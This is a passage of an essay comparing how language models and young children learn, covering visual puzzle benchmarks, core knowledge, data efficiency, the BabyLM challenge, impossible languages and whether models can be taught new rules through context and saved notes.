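Before the real test, the children in the toy study practised on an unrelated change, a dot added to a geometric shape, and the researchers told them whether they were right. Anyone who failed the practice three times did not go on to the test. Adults went through the same procedure. It could have given people an unfair advantage over the models, as instructions and feedback did in the grammar experiment that Lampinen criticised.

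Yiu and colleagues checked this by giving the models two solved examples of each kind of change, which is more relevant help than the children had. The models did not improve. Nor did they improve when asked to write step-by-step instructions, reconsider their answers or describe the change in computer code, or when given the simpler wording that developmental psychologists had prepared for the children. A few examples had removed the gap in grammar but not this one, so the models probably lacked more than an understanding of what the task was.

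A 300-token output limit did put every model except o1 at a disadvantage, because it left little room for working through a problem. Later results suggest that this matters. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3's score fell from 80.8% to 58.1% when they set it to reason as little as possible.

The questions also helped the children. Another twenty children, who only had to choose the final picture for the three harder kinds of change, did worse than those the researchers had first asked what had changed and how. Adults were about as accurate without these questions but slower. The questions improved o1's answers about rotation but harmed those about reflection. So some of what looks like a small child's unaided reasoning depended on an adult directing the child's attention. That supports the argument from teaching, but it also shows how little teaching a child may need, since questions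 that contained no answers made a difference within a single session.

It is harder to tell how closely the instructions for children and models matched in BabyVision. Three-year-olds generally can't read, so someone must have read the questions to them and may have explained a word or pointed at the picture. The models got the questions in writing and had to put their answers in a fixed format. Chen and colleagues trained one model, a small version of Qwen, on 1,400 similar puzzles with a reward for correct answers. Its score rose only from 13.1% to 17.9%, and on following lines and paths it fell slightly, from 10.8% to 9.6%. But if the model couldn't make out the lines, more practice of this sort was unlikely to help.

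### Passing on what is known and finding out what is true

Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print and libraries. Such technologies pass on what people have already discovered, and a model trained on human text can do this very well without being something that makes discoveries. Children learn from other people too, but they also explore, trying things out to see what is true, including things nobody has told them. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) illustrates the limits of AI with three stories, about a golem, stone soup and a digital child.

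The teapot experiment fits this view well. In ordinary writing, compasses appear with rulers, so a system that only passed on common associations would choose the ruler. But participants didn't handle the objects to see what they would do, and in KiVA and BabyVision, too, they looked at finished pictures and answered questions. These studies cover only part of Gopnik's contrast, because they test whether a model can go beyond common associations but not whether it can find something out by trying.

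ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games that players must work out by playing, comes closer. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, though ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 62.7% with its own standard set-up. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot explore at all. But each game is still a small world with fixed rules and a way to win, whereas a child in a kitchen chooses what to investigate. Gopnik's contrast is more convincing as a description of where models get most of their knowledge than as a limit on what they can do.

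### Core knowledge

Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, think that models lack what psychologists call core knowledge. This is a basic grasp of objects, actions, number, space and other people that appears too early in children to come from language. Luo and colleagues cite findings that people in even the most remote cultures have these abilities, and that some of them depend on specialised networks in young children's brains. Psychologists disagree about whether the knowledge is inborn or learned very early, but the argument doesn't depend on which is right.

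Much of the evidence comes from experiments that measure how long infants look at something. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up and over like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. Sometimes the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and sometimes it seemed to pass through the space where the box was. The infants looked longer when it seemed to pass through, which suggests that they expected the box to still be there. Looking time is an indirect measure, and critics have asked whether infants are responding to simpler features of the display.

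In people, according to Luo and colleagues, complex abilities develop on top of simple ones. For example, learning that spreading out a row of coins doesn't change how many there are prepares a child for arithmetic. Models can acquire the complex abilities without that base. One study they cite found that GPT-4o came close to people at understanding intentions, which children manage at six or seven at the earliest. But it failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can do at about three. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that the missing base also explains why a model can solve a hard problem and then fail when a detail changes.

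BabyVision is weak evidence that models fail because they lack core knowledge. If that had caused most of the failures, larger pictures should not have helped so much. But many of the puzzles, such as mazes and folded paper, have little to do with what infants know, so the improvement doesn't count strongly against the theory either. The methods also differ, since psychologists credit an infant with knowing about hidden objects because it looks longer at an impossible event, while a model has to answer a question. A closer equivalent would be measuring whether the model gives an impossible continuation a lower probability than a possible one, as Hu and Frank did with grammar.

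Luo and colleagues think that language models lack core knowledge, but not that their architecture rules it out. They think that making models bigger may never supply this knowledge but that different training could, so they propose generating large amounts of artificial training material about simple situations. This proposal is a modern form of the argument from teaching, with the advantage that it specifies what the models still need to be taught. If models trained on such material learned about hidden objects and other people's viewpoints, and then also became more reliable at harder problems, that would be good evidence for the whole account. If they learned only the simple tasks, the claim that complex abilities depend on core knowledge would be in doubt.

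### Why a model has no mental age

In Zhan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 scored 95.3% on MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, and 55.1% on BabyVision under the same conditions. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored below the six-year-olds in January, scores 92.8% on a collection of university-level questions from thirty subjects. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems would take a professional mathematician a long time.

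A child's abilities tend to develop together, with the simpler ones first, so an age is a useful summary of them, though a rough one. Luo and colleagues note that most theorists have given up Jean Piaget's distinct stages, partly because studies found different ages at which children acquire each ability. An age doesn't summarize a model's abilities even within one test. On BabyVision's questions about rotated patterns, the Chinese model Doubao 1.8 scored 70% and Gemini 3 Pro 55%, but on following lines through crossings, Gemini scored 83.3% and Doubao 11.1%, so neither model can be called the older. For the same reason, Blake Lemoine's comparison of LaMDA to a child of seven or eight has no definite meaning, and neither does an average between a toddler and a professor.

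Still, the order of difficulty for models partly matches the order for people. In the toy study, o1 tended to make more mistakes on the kinds of change that children got wrong more often and that adults took longer over. Yiu and colleagues rightly add that this does not mean that models and children work in the same way. But the result suggests that some tasks are harder for both, at least when the tasks are closely related.

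These results support Rodney Brooks's warning against inferring one ability from another in machines. Chen and colleagues' chart, which places models beside children aged three, six, ten and twelve, also suggests a kind of development that no released model has gone through. A three-year-old who fails the puzzles will probably solve most of them at six, and will be the same person, with the same memories and three more years of learning. Scores on BabyVision rose between January and July because companies released new models and gave them tools, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview itself learned nothing from the puzzles it got wrong.

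## Models trained on as much language as a child hears

A five-year-old has heard about 50 million words and handles the grammar of sentences much as adults do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, take the estimated word count from research on child development. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of models released in 2025 whose weights anyone can download, on about 36 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so this is roughly 27 trillion words, or 540,000 times what the child has heard.

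Estimates of how much language children hear vary widely. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, writes that small children hear at most a few thousand words a day. At 5,000 a day, a child would have heard only nine million by the age of five, and the ratio would be about three million. Dwarkesh, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, counts up to adulthood instead, at 2,000 words an hour, and arrives at about 200 million tokens. Qwen3 was trained on 180,000 times as many. For the models of a few years ago, Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the difference at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. With ratios this large, a fivefold error in the child's total would hardly matter.

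The ratio exaggerates how much text a model needs to learn a language. Qwen3's corpus covers over a hundred languages, as well as computer code and mathematics, which is far more than any five-year-old has learned. To compare a model and a child as learners of a single language, researchers have to train the model on about as much language as a child hears.

### Counting what a child sees

A counter-argument associated with Yann LeCun is that a child takes in almost as much data as a language model if the input is measured in bytes and includes vision, so there is no great difference in efficiency to explain. Suppose the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second and a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four. The child has then taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴. Qwen3's training text, at roughly four bytes a token, comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

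But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. An hour of looking at the same bedroom wall produces billions of bytes and very little new information. Dwarkesh estimates that everything a person senses up to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which is still hundreds of times less than Qwen3's corpus. Nobody knows how many words of text a second of vision is equivalent to, so counting sensory input makes the ratio of model data to human data uncertain but doesn't show that it is small.

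Dwarkesh also points out that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, and concludes that the sensory data they lack cannot be what makes people intelligent. The evidence shows that a child can become intelligent without sight or without hearing, but not that a child could do so without any senses, and a blind child still touches, hears and moves. His claim that deaf people who sign and read take in far less language than others is doubtful, because a child who grows up among signers may see signing all day.

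### Evolution and the size of the brain

Another reply is that evolution did part of the learning, so a newborn resembles a pretrained model. Dwarkesh objects that the genome is too small. It has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 750 megabytes (he says three gigabytes, but the difference doesn't affect his argument). The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Genes therefore cannot contain anything like the contents of a trained network, and he thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings and goals for learning.

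That could still be a large advantage. Linguists who believe in innate grammar suppose that genes rule out most of the grammars a child might otherwise consider, not that genes store a vocabulary. A short list of restrictions can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, so the size of the genome is no argument against their view.

Evolution does less to explain why a pretrained model still needs so much material to learn each further skill. According to Dwarkesh, companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model being trained by reward may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

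Perhaps people learn from less because their networks are bigger. Larger models do learn more from the same text, and Dwarkesh compares the brain's 100 trillion connections with about five trillion weights in a leading model. To see how much size could help, he uses a formula from a 2022 study at DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla scaling law. It predicts a model's average error *L* in guessing the next token from its number of weights *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

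*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the other constants come from experiments, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If a developer divides computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without increasing the error, so *D* could shrink by a factor of 1.82 raised to the power 1/0.28, or about 8.5.

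So even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the data, while a child learns from less than a ten-thousandth. The law describes one kind of network under one kind of training, and extrapolating it to an infinitely large model is risky. If it is roughly right, though, making today's models bigger will never let them learn as efficiently as a child, and people must learn in some other way or start with something the models lack. That would be a gulf in learning between people and models of this type, though a new design might still close it.

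### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers have run a yearly competition, the BabyLM challenge, to train the best language model on about as much language as a child hears. The main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. The organisers provide a corpus with 29 million words of conversation with young children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia, and the rest is mostly dialogue (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Competitors may also assemble their own corpus.

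The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-BERT had the best result in Bazin and colleagues' review, scoring 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and the combined judgments of twenty adults score 96%.

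Ten times as much text therefore raised the score by only five percentage points. Bazin and colleagues conclude that good grammar still requires far more data than a human gets, but for BLiMP this seems too strong. Charpentier and colleagues report that some entries did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which was trained on far more text. A network can learn most of the ordinary grammar that BLiMP covers from as much language as a child hears.

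Models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still get right. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A simpler rule, to move the first "is", would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Both rules work for "The dog is hungry", and short sentences like that make up most of what a child hears. The correct rule depends on how words group into phrases, while the simpler one depends only on their order. Noam Chomsky argued that children choose the correct rule because they have an innate bias towards it, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus.

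When Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of conversations with children, the networks did not learn the phrase-based rule. In a later study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-2, an early OpenAI design that many of these experiments use, scored 65% on a collection of such constructions after training on 10 million words. On questions it scored barely above chance, and training on 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues infer that these models do not refute Chomsky, contrary to what some researchers have claimed. They add that the failures don't prove him right either, because another learner without innate grammar might succeed.

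Small models also do better at grammar than at other parts of language. On a BabyLM test of knowledge about the everyday world, most models scored within a few points of the 50% that guessing would give. Another test uses invented words, such as a verb "veed" whose past tense might be "veeded", "ved" or "vode". The models' choices began to resemble people's only after the models had processed somewhere between 10 and 50 million words. Askari and colleagues tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words scored well below children.

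Charpentier and colleagues briefly mention another limitation. They had hoped to test the models by putting instructions or examples in a prompt, but found that models trained on so little text do not reliably learn in context. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the parts of a network that make in-context learning possible form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. These parts find an earlier pattern in the text and continue it. Even the lower figure is nearly twenty times the largest BabyLM corpus. A small child can copy what someone has just demonstrated, so this difference may matter more than a few points of grammar.

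### How childlike is the training?

These models have some advantages over a child. The 2025 rules allow up to ten passes over the text, so a model in the main track can process a billion words, and the first two competitions set no limit. The organisers originally justified repeated passes by arguing that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has shown that remembering a sentence works like hearing it again. GPT-BERT's designers also took a third of its training text from a collection written by a much larger language model, so GPT-BERT may have indirectly gained some of what the larger model had learned.

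In other ways the models have a harder task than a child. Their training data includes no tone of voice and no speaker, and in the main tracks it includes no visual input.

Making the text more childlike has not made a consistent difference. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP when trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as when trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Putting simple sentences first, as parents roughly do, has not reliably helped, though ordering the text by the model's own predictions has. Bazin and colleagues think that a good model of a child should be sensitive to what matters to a child, and they take these results as a sign that models and children learn by different computations. The evidence about speech to children is weaker than the rest, because children may not need such speech. Bazin and colleagues mention a study of the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia,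 whose children hear very little speech addressed to them and learn their language anyway.

### A learner with a teacher

In 2025 the organisers added a track in which the learner gets feedback, a small but direct test of whether teaching can make up for a shortage of text. A student model may work with a teacher model trained on far more text. The student may receive at most 100 million words, including everything the teacher writes to it, and may produce at most 100 million of its own. It may not see the teacher's weights or probabilities, so it has to learn from the teacher's words or marks.

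The organisers built a baseline for others to beat. In each of twenty rounds, the student model got the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation. The teacher, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, revised the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The organisers then trained the student on the corrected passage, and after that trained it to prefer the teacher's version to its own.

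Charpentier and colleagues score each model on language tasks and on how closely its behaviour resembles people's, for example whether the words it finds improbable are the ones people read slowly. The student had the same design as a GPT-2 model that learned from the plain corpus, which makes the two easy to compare:

| Model | Language tasks | Resemblance to people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
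| GPT-2 without a teacher | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 with a teacher's corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| Winner of the interaction track | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| Best GPT-BERT without a teacher | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

Corrections slightly lowered the language score and raised the score for human resemblance. Changing the network's design and training objective helped much more. Charpentier and colleagues accept that interaction is not yet as effective as plain pretraining, but they expect it to remain worth studying.

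This result counts against the idea that any sort of teaching would make up for missing data, but it counts less against Turing, because the lessons were poor. In the winning entry, the student continued a story and the teacher marked the result for readability, coherence and creativity. The student could not learn from a mark what was wrong, a drawback Turing had noted in punishment. The corrections carried more information, but the teacher had to guess what the student had been trying to write, whereas a parent who hears "more juice" can usually see the cup and work out what the child means. The rules would also have allowed explanations in plain language, but a student without reliable in-context learning could have made little use of them.

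*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the 2026 competition, adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The new track should help to show which of these findings are specific to English.

### What a transcript leaves out

*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, August 2026) reported that infants learn language much better than chatbots. The article summarises a feature in *MIT Technology Review*, not a new experiment. The feature's reporters interviewed researchers including Michael Frank of Stanford, who said that toddlers start producing recognisable sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. If you train GPT-2 on 30 million, he said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". The BabyLM results mostly support him, but GPT-2 still picks the grammatical sentence three times out of four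 after training on 100 million words, so a model can learn a good deal of grammar and still produce nonsense.

In his 2023 article, Frank listed three possible reasons why children learn language so efficiently: they already have some concepts, they connect words with what they perceive, and they learn from people who interact with them. The first resembles the core knowledge that Luo and colleagues think models lack. Experiments with cameras provide evidence about the second.

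In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a network on recordings from a camera that one small child had worn on his head. They gave the network single frames of the video with transcripts of what people were saying at the time, about 250,000 words counting repetitions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* quotes Vong as saying that the network had no built-in clues about language. The network still learned to match a number of everyday words with pictures of the things they name.

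That is a striking result for a model trained on half a per cent of the words a five-year-old has heard. It shows that a learner with no innate knowledge of language can work out what some words refer to from what is in view when people say them. But the model learned mainly the names of visible objects, and it received the words as a written transcript, whereas an infant first has to pick them out of a stream of sound.

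More footage has not yet produced much better models. Researchers at Meta, Stanford, the University of Tokyo and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris have set up a successor, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, with about 1,000 hours of unedited video from cameras on young children's heads. Yeniçağ's *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor* reports that models that do well on tidy collections of pictures fell far short of expectations on the challenge. In unedited video, the camera swings about and people often talk about things that are out of sight. Results on BabyLM's own track for text and pictures have also been disappointing. Nobody beat the organisers' example models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored below them.

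Children solve part of this problem by paying attention to the speaker. In an experiment described in Nautilus, toddlers aged 16 to 19 months played with one toy while another object was hidden in a bucket. An adult looked into the bucket and said, "It's a modi!" A system that linked words with whatever was in view would have attached the word to the toy. The toddlers looked up, followed the adult's gaze and later tended to choose the object from the bucket as the modi. When the word came from a loudspeaker, children were less likely to attach it to anything.

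A head camera records the toy and the word but little of what the adult meant, so a network that learns from the video has to find the right link between word and object among many accidental ones. Children also create their own evidence. Caroline Rowland, quoted in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, notes that they crawl towards new toys, put things in their mouths and point at what interests them. Her paper sets out a theory of how children learn language and does not measure how much data each of these habits saves. Nobody has yet given a network the same opportunities and counted the words it needed.

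### Languages that no child could learn

Chomsky also makes the opposite complaint, that language models can learn too much. In a 2023 newspaper essay, "The False Promise of ChatGPT", he and two co-authors argued that models learn humanly impossible languages just as easily as humanly possible ones. If so, they are not learning language as children do, because limits on what children can learn are supposed to explain why they learn language so quickly.

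Researchers build an impossible language by changing ordinary sentences according to a rule that no human language would use. English negates "The cat chased the mouse" by putting "did not" before the verb, and does the same in "The cat that lives next door did not chase the mouse". A speaker has to recognise the subject as a unit, without counting its words. An impossible rule could put "not" at the end of a sentence with an odd number of words and at the beginning of one with an even number. The original sentence has five words, so its negative would be "The cat chased the mouse not". Adding an adjective makes six, so the negative becomes "Not the cat chased the small mouse". Two other methods are to reverse the sentence, which gives "Mouse the chased cat the", and to shuffle its words at random.

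Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim in 2024 by training GPT-2 models on the BabyLM corpus and on altered versions of it. They compared the models' perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The models learned ordinary English best and generally did worse the more impossible the language was, which seemed to refute Chomsky.

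Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, reject that conclusion. They rely on an analysis by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who pointed out that the models did worst on randomly shuffled sentences, which have no structure and so aren't a language at all. With altered languages that did have structure, the differences were small or absent, and Bowers thought the general complexity of the rules could explain what remained. Bolhuis and colleagues also cite two studies, by Luo, Ramscar and Love and by Ziv and colleagues, in which models learned reversed English about as well as ordinary English.

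They are right about the shuffled sentences. Random shuffling destroys information, so any learner, human or machine, would find the next word harder to predict. Reversing a sentence destroys no information, because the probability of the whole sentence is the same whether one multiplies the probabilities of its words from left to right or right to left. An ideal predictor would therefore have the same total error in both directions. If a model does worse on reversed text, the reason must lie in how it learns.

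Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, tested reversal and a negation rule based on whether the number of words is odd or even, but not shuffling. They trained small GPT-2 models on short artificial sentences and on the BabyLM corpus. Reversed text was clearly harder to learn, with a final error up to 2.25 times that for ordinary text. The negation rule was harder on the short sentences but made almost no difference on BabyLM. LSTMs, an older type of network, did about equally well on all the versions. Wang and Ma trained each model only once, so they warn that they cannot rule out chance.

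Their result for reversal conflicts with the two studies that Bolhuis and colleagues cite, and it is unclear why. It also has limited relevance to Chomsky's claim, because a reversed sentence keeps its phrases together ("mouse the" is still a unit) and languages differ widely in word order. The counting rule is closer to what he had in mind, and the near absence of a difference on BabyLM seems to favour him. But the rule moves only one word, so a model could fail to learn it with little effect on its average error over a long sentence. That may be why the difference appeared only with short sentences. A better test would measure how much probability the model gives to "not" exactly where the rule requires it.

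Even if Chomsky is right, the ability to learn an impossible language is an extra ability rather than a limitation. But it may make real languages harder to learn, because a learner that considers every possible rule needs more examples to find the right one. The models that could not form questions after 50 million words may have had this problem. Their failures are better evidence that models lack a child's bias towards phrases than any experiment with impossible languages so far.

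### The slow chess master

Chen and colleagues accept that children learn from far fewer examples but deny that this matters, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi replied in the comments on Daily Nous that the disparity is too great for this comparison. She thought the easiest explanation was that a baby recognises a pattern while a model learns from the sheer amount of data. David Duffy asked whether learning from less really means that the two processes cannot be compared, and Joshua Harris replied that it is at least strong evidence. The BabyLM results make Freschi's explanation look too simple, since a network can pick up most of basic grammar from a child-sized corpus. Her explanation does fit the rarer constructions, which models fail to learn from as much data as a child needs.

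Dwarkesh states the critics' position most clearly when he offers sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. By that definition, a model trained on a huge corpus may be very skilled without being very intelligent. He doesn't think this makes models less useful for common kinds of work. It would be absurd to train a person who had to read every public program before writing one, but a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses.

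Which side is right depends on what one wants to predict. If the two chess masters play each other tomorrow, how long each one trained doesn't help predict the winner, but if both take up an unfamiliar game, the one who learned chess in a year is more likely to win.

A model's learning speed, however, differs between pretraining and in-context learning. In pretraining, it needs thousands of times more language than a child. Once it has processed enough text for in-context learning to develop, it can pick up some new tasks from a handful of examples, as the models in Lampinen's grammar experiment did. The slow chess master has no equivalent faster way of learning, because he learns his second game with the same brain and in much the same way as his first.

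## Can a language model be taught something new?

People who raise the teachability objection say that today's language models don't learn new things quickly once trained. This is a separate claim from the one about training text, because a learner that needed thousands of lifetimes of text to acquire English could still learn quickly afterwards. A popular statement of the objection is *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help with essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. He was more troubled that they didn't improve. His human editors kept getting better, because they noticed small things and thought about what his audience liked.

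Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching a child the saxophone. The child blows into the instrument, hears how it sounds and adjusts. Suppose instead that each pupil gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil has to read the notes and then play Charlie Parker on her first try. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but according to Patel it is the only way users can teach a model.

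In the analogy, each pupil lacks the previous one's experience and must learn from notes on a skill that words convey badly. But some of what people teach a model can be written down in full, such as the fact that a company's financial year starts in April. The pupils are also beginners, unlike a language model. A substitute violinist can read an absent player's pencil marks and play well that evening because the substitute already knows the violin. The analogy is most convincing for skills that a model does not yet have and that nobody can fully put into words.

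### What Sutskever, Sutton and Karpathy think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, says in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and works through every known problem. He says a student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well will probably have the better career. Sutskever has also seen models fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

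In the same conversation, Patel separates the question of why models need so much more data than people from the question of why it is harder to teach them what we want, whatever the amount of data. People often confuse the two. A senior researcher can teach a junior one a way of thinking by showing them some code and talking through a problem, without any graded exercises.

Sutskever's explanation is that people have a better way of learning. He argues that evolution may have prepared us to see and move, but that mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. This argument is inconclusive, because people may learn mathematics with abilities that evolved for something else, such as a sense of space. Sutskever thinks machines could learn as people do and has ideas about how, but he would not discuss them in public.

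Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can improve by trial and reward. In *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), he argues that language models start in the wrong place because they learn what a person would say in a situation, whereas an animal learns what happens when it does something. He says that a model in conversation has no goal that would make one reply right and another wrong, and that a surprising answer from the user does not change the model. Patel objected that models drop a line of reasoning when they notice a mistake, and that a model which won gold at the mathematical olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a model can have a goal in mathematics, but said that the consequences there can be calculated, while in the physical world a learner has to find them out.

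Sutton's view counts against the argument from teaching as much as against language models, because he doubts that teaching matters much. He points out that infants wave their hands without being shown how and that squirrels learn about the world without school, which he regards as a recent exception in one species. If he is right, the twenty years of schooling and contact with other people that Turing described are not the main source of a graduate's intelligence. Patel answered with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to trial and error.

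People acquire arithmetic and writing through that addition, so it can't be small if the question is what separates human minds from machines. Sutton also goes too far when he says that animals have no basic process for learning by imitation, since young songbirds learn their songs from adults.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, disagrees with Sutton about where training should start. In *Andrej Karpathy* (Patel, 2025), he recalls a project there to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts from nothing hits keys at random, so it rarely earns the rewards it needs to learn. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which have already learned what a web page is during pretraining. Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, which enables a newborn zebra to run within minutes.

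Karpathy said in October 2025 that language models had no equivalent of a later step in human learning. A person builds up a store of recent events during the day, and during sleep the brain somehow turns part of it into lasting knowledge.

### Explaining a rule in the conversation

Suppose a family lets a language model plan its dinners and order the groceries. Anna is allergic to nuts, so the father tells the model not to order any except in the weeks she spends with her mother. Anna's eight-year-old brother needs to hear this only once to remember it next month. He can probably also work out, without being told, that nuts are fine while Anna is at summer camp, and that a cake for her to take to her mother's must not contain any.

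The father can teach the model by typing the rule into the conversation, which changes its context but not its weights. The lesson takes effect at once but lasts only as long as the conversation. A good model will probably handle both the camp and the cake, because it learned about allergies in training.

Patel compares how much storage a network has for its training material and for its context. One version of Llama 3 has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of storage per token. Each token in the context window gets about 320 kilobytes of temporary storage, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of a book read a year ago, and the context to working memory. The ratio measures storage space, not how much the model has learned, since no single word contains 320 kilobytes of information. A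 long context therefore takes a lot of memory. At 320 kilobytes per token, 2,000 household rules of 40 tokens each would take up more than 25 gigabytes in every conversation.

Patterns learned in training can also lead a model to break a rule given in its context. When Karpathy wrote nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot, he used his own method of synchronizing eight processors. The coding models of 2025 kept trying to replace it with the standard method, which is far more common in published code. A model trained on thousands of brownie recipes might add walnuts to the order for the same reason.

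Jiang and colleagues measured in 2025 how fully models take up corrections. One model tried to solve a problem, a second model with access to the answer explained what had gone wrong, and the first model tried again. Even with this feedback, the models they tested, including Claude 3.7, scored lower than they would have if they had fully used it. Forbidding answers the model had already tried helped, but didn't close the gap. Pupils don't take up every correction either, so models may fall short of an ideal learner without falling short of people.

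Models do need outside help. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, review evidence that when a model checks its own reasoning without external feedback, it often fails to improve its answers and sometimes makes them worse. They point out that the same system produces the reasoning and judges it, so an early mistake can affect both.

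### A language from one grammar book

The rule about nuts is short and consists of ideas the model already has. An unfamiliar language is a harder test. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues chose Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesia and almost no presence on the web. They gave language models several hundred pages of a linguist's reference material and asked them to translate. They scored the results with chrF, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its sequences of letters match those in a reference translation.

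| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model, 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| A person who learned from the same material | 51.6 | 57.0 |

In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in all the material at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had. The model could not translate Kalamang until it was given a book on the language. The argument from teaching predicts this sort of result.

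Aycock and colleagues then found that almost all of the improvement came from the book's example sentences with their translations, and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. An ordinary translation program, fine-tuned on the examples, did about as well as a language model given the whole book. In 2025 Pei and colleagues found much the same for Manchu, where a good dictionary and good examples helped a great deal and a grammar hardly helped at all. They also ran the test with the Manchu text enciphered, so that the models could not rely on any Manchu from their training.

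Michie wanted to teach a child machine by precept as well as by example, but these models learned mainly by example. The studies don't show whether people are different, because nobody gave one person the examples and another the explanations. Explanations may also help the reasoning models released since then more. But the results are a reason for caution about the father's rule, which is pure precept. A model can act on that rule because allergies and custody weeks are familiar from its training, and it might do worse with a rule about something new to it.

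### Keeping notes

The family's software can save the rule as a note and put it back into the context when it seems relevant. The weights still do not change, but the lesson now lasts beyond the conversation. Storing a note takes almost no resources, but each retrieved note takes up part of the context window.

Notes fail when they leave out something that matters later. A program that summarises the conversation might reduce the father's explanation to "the family avoids nuts" and omit the exception and the reason. Patel noticed this with Claude Code, a programming tool that compresses long sessions into summaries. The tool would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary didn't include the reason for it. Notes also fail when the software doesn't retrieve them. It might miss the note about nuts when asked for "something sweet for Anna to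 take on Friday", because the request doesn't mention nuts.

Developers have since worked on both problems. In November 2026 Meta gave its assistant Muse a feature called Active Memory, which keeps important facts from earlier conversations and looks for those relevant to the current task. IT之家's *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本，主动记忆与专注能力下放* (2026) reports that Muse now uses the key context correctly in 90% of tasks, up from 76%, though these are Meta's own figures and no outside body has checked them. This is a clear improvement, but one mistake in ten would still be too many for a family relying on Muse to remember an allergy.

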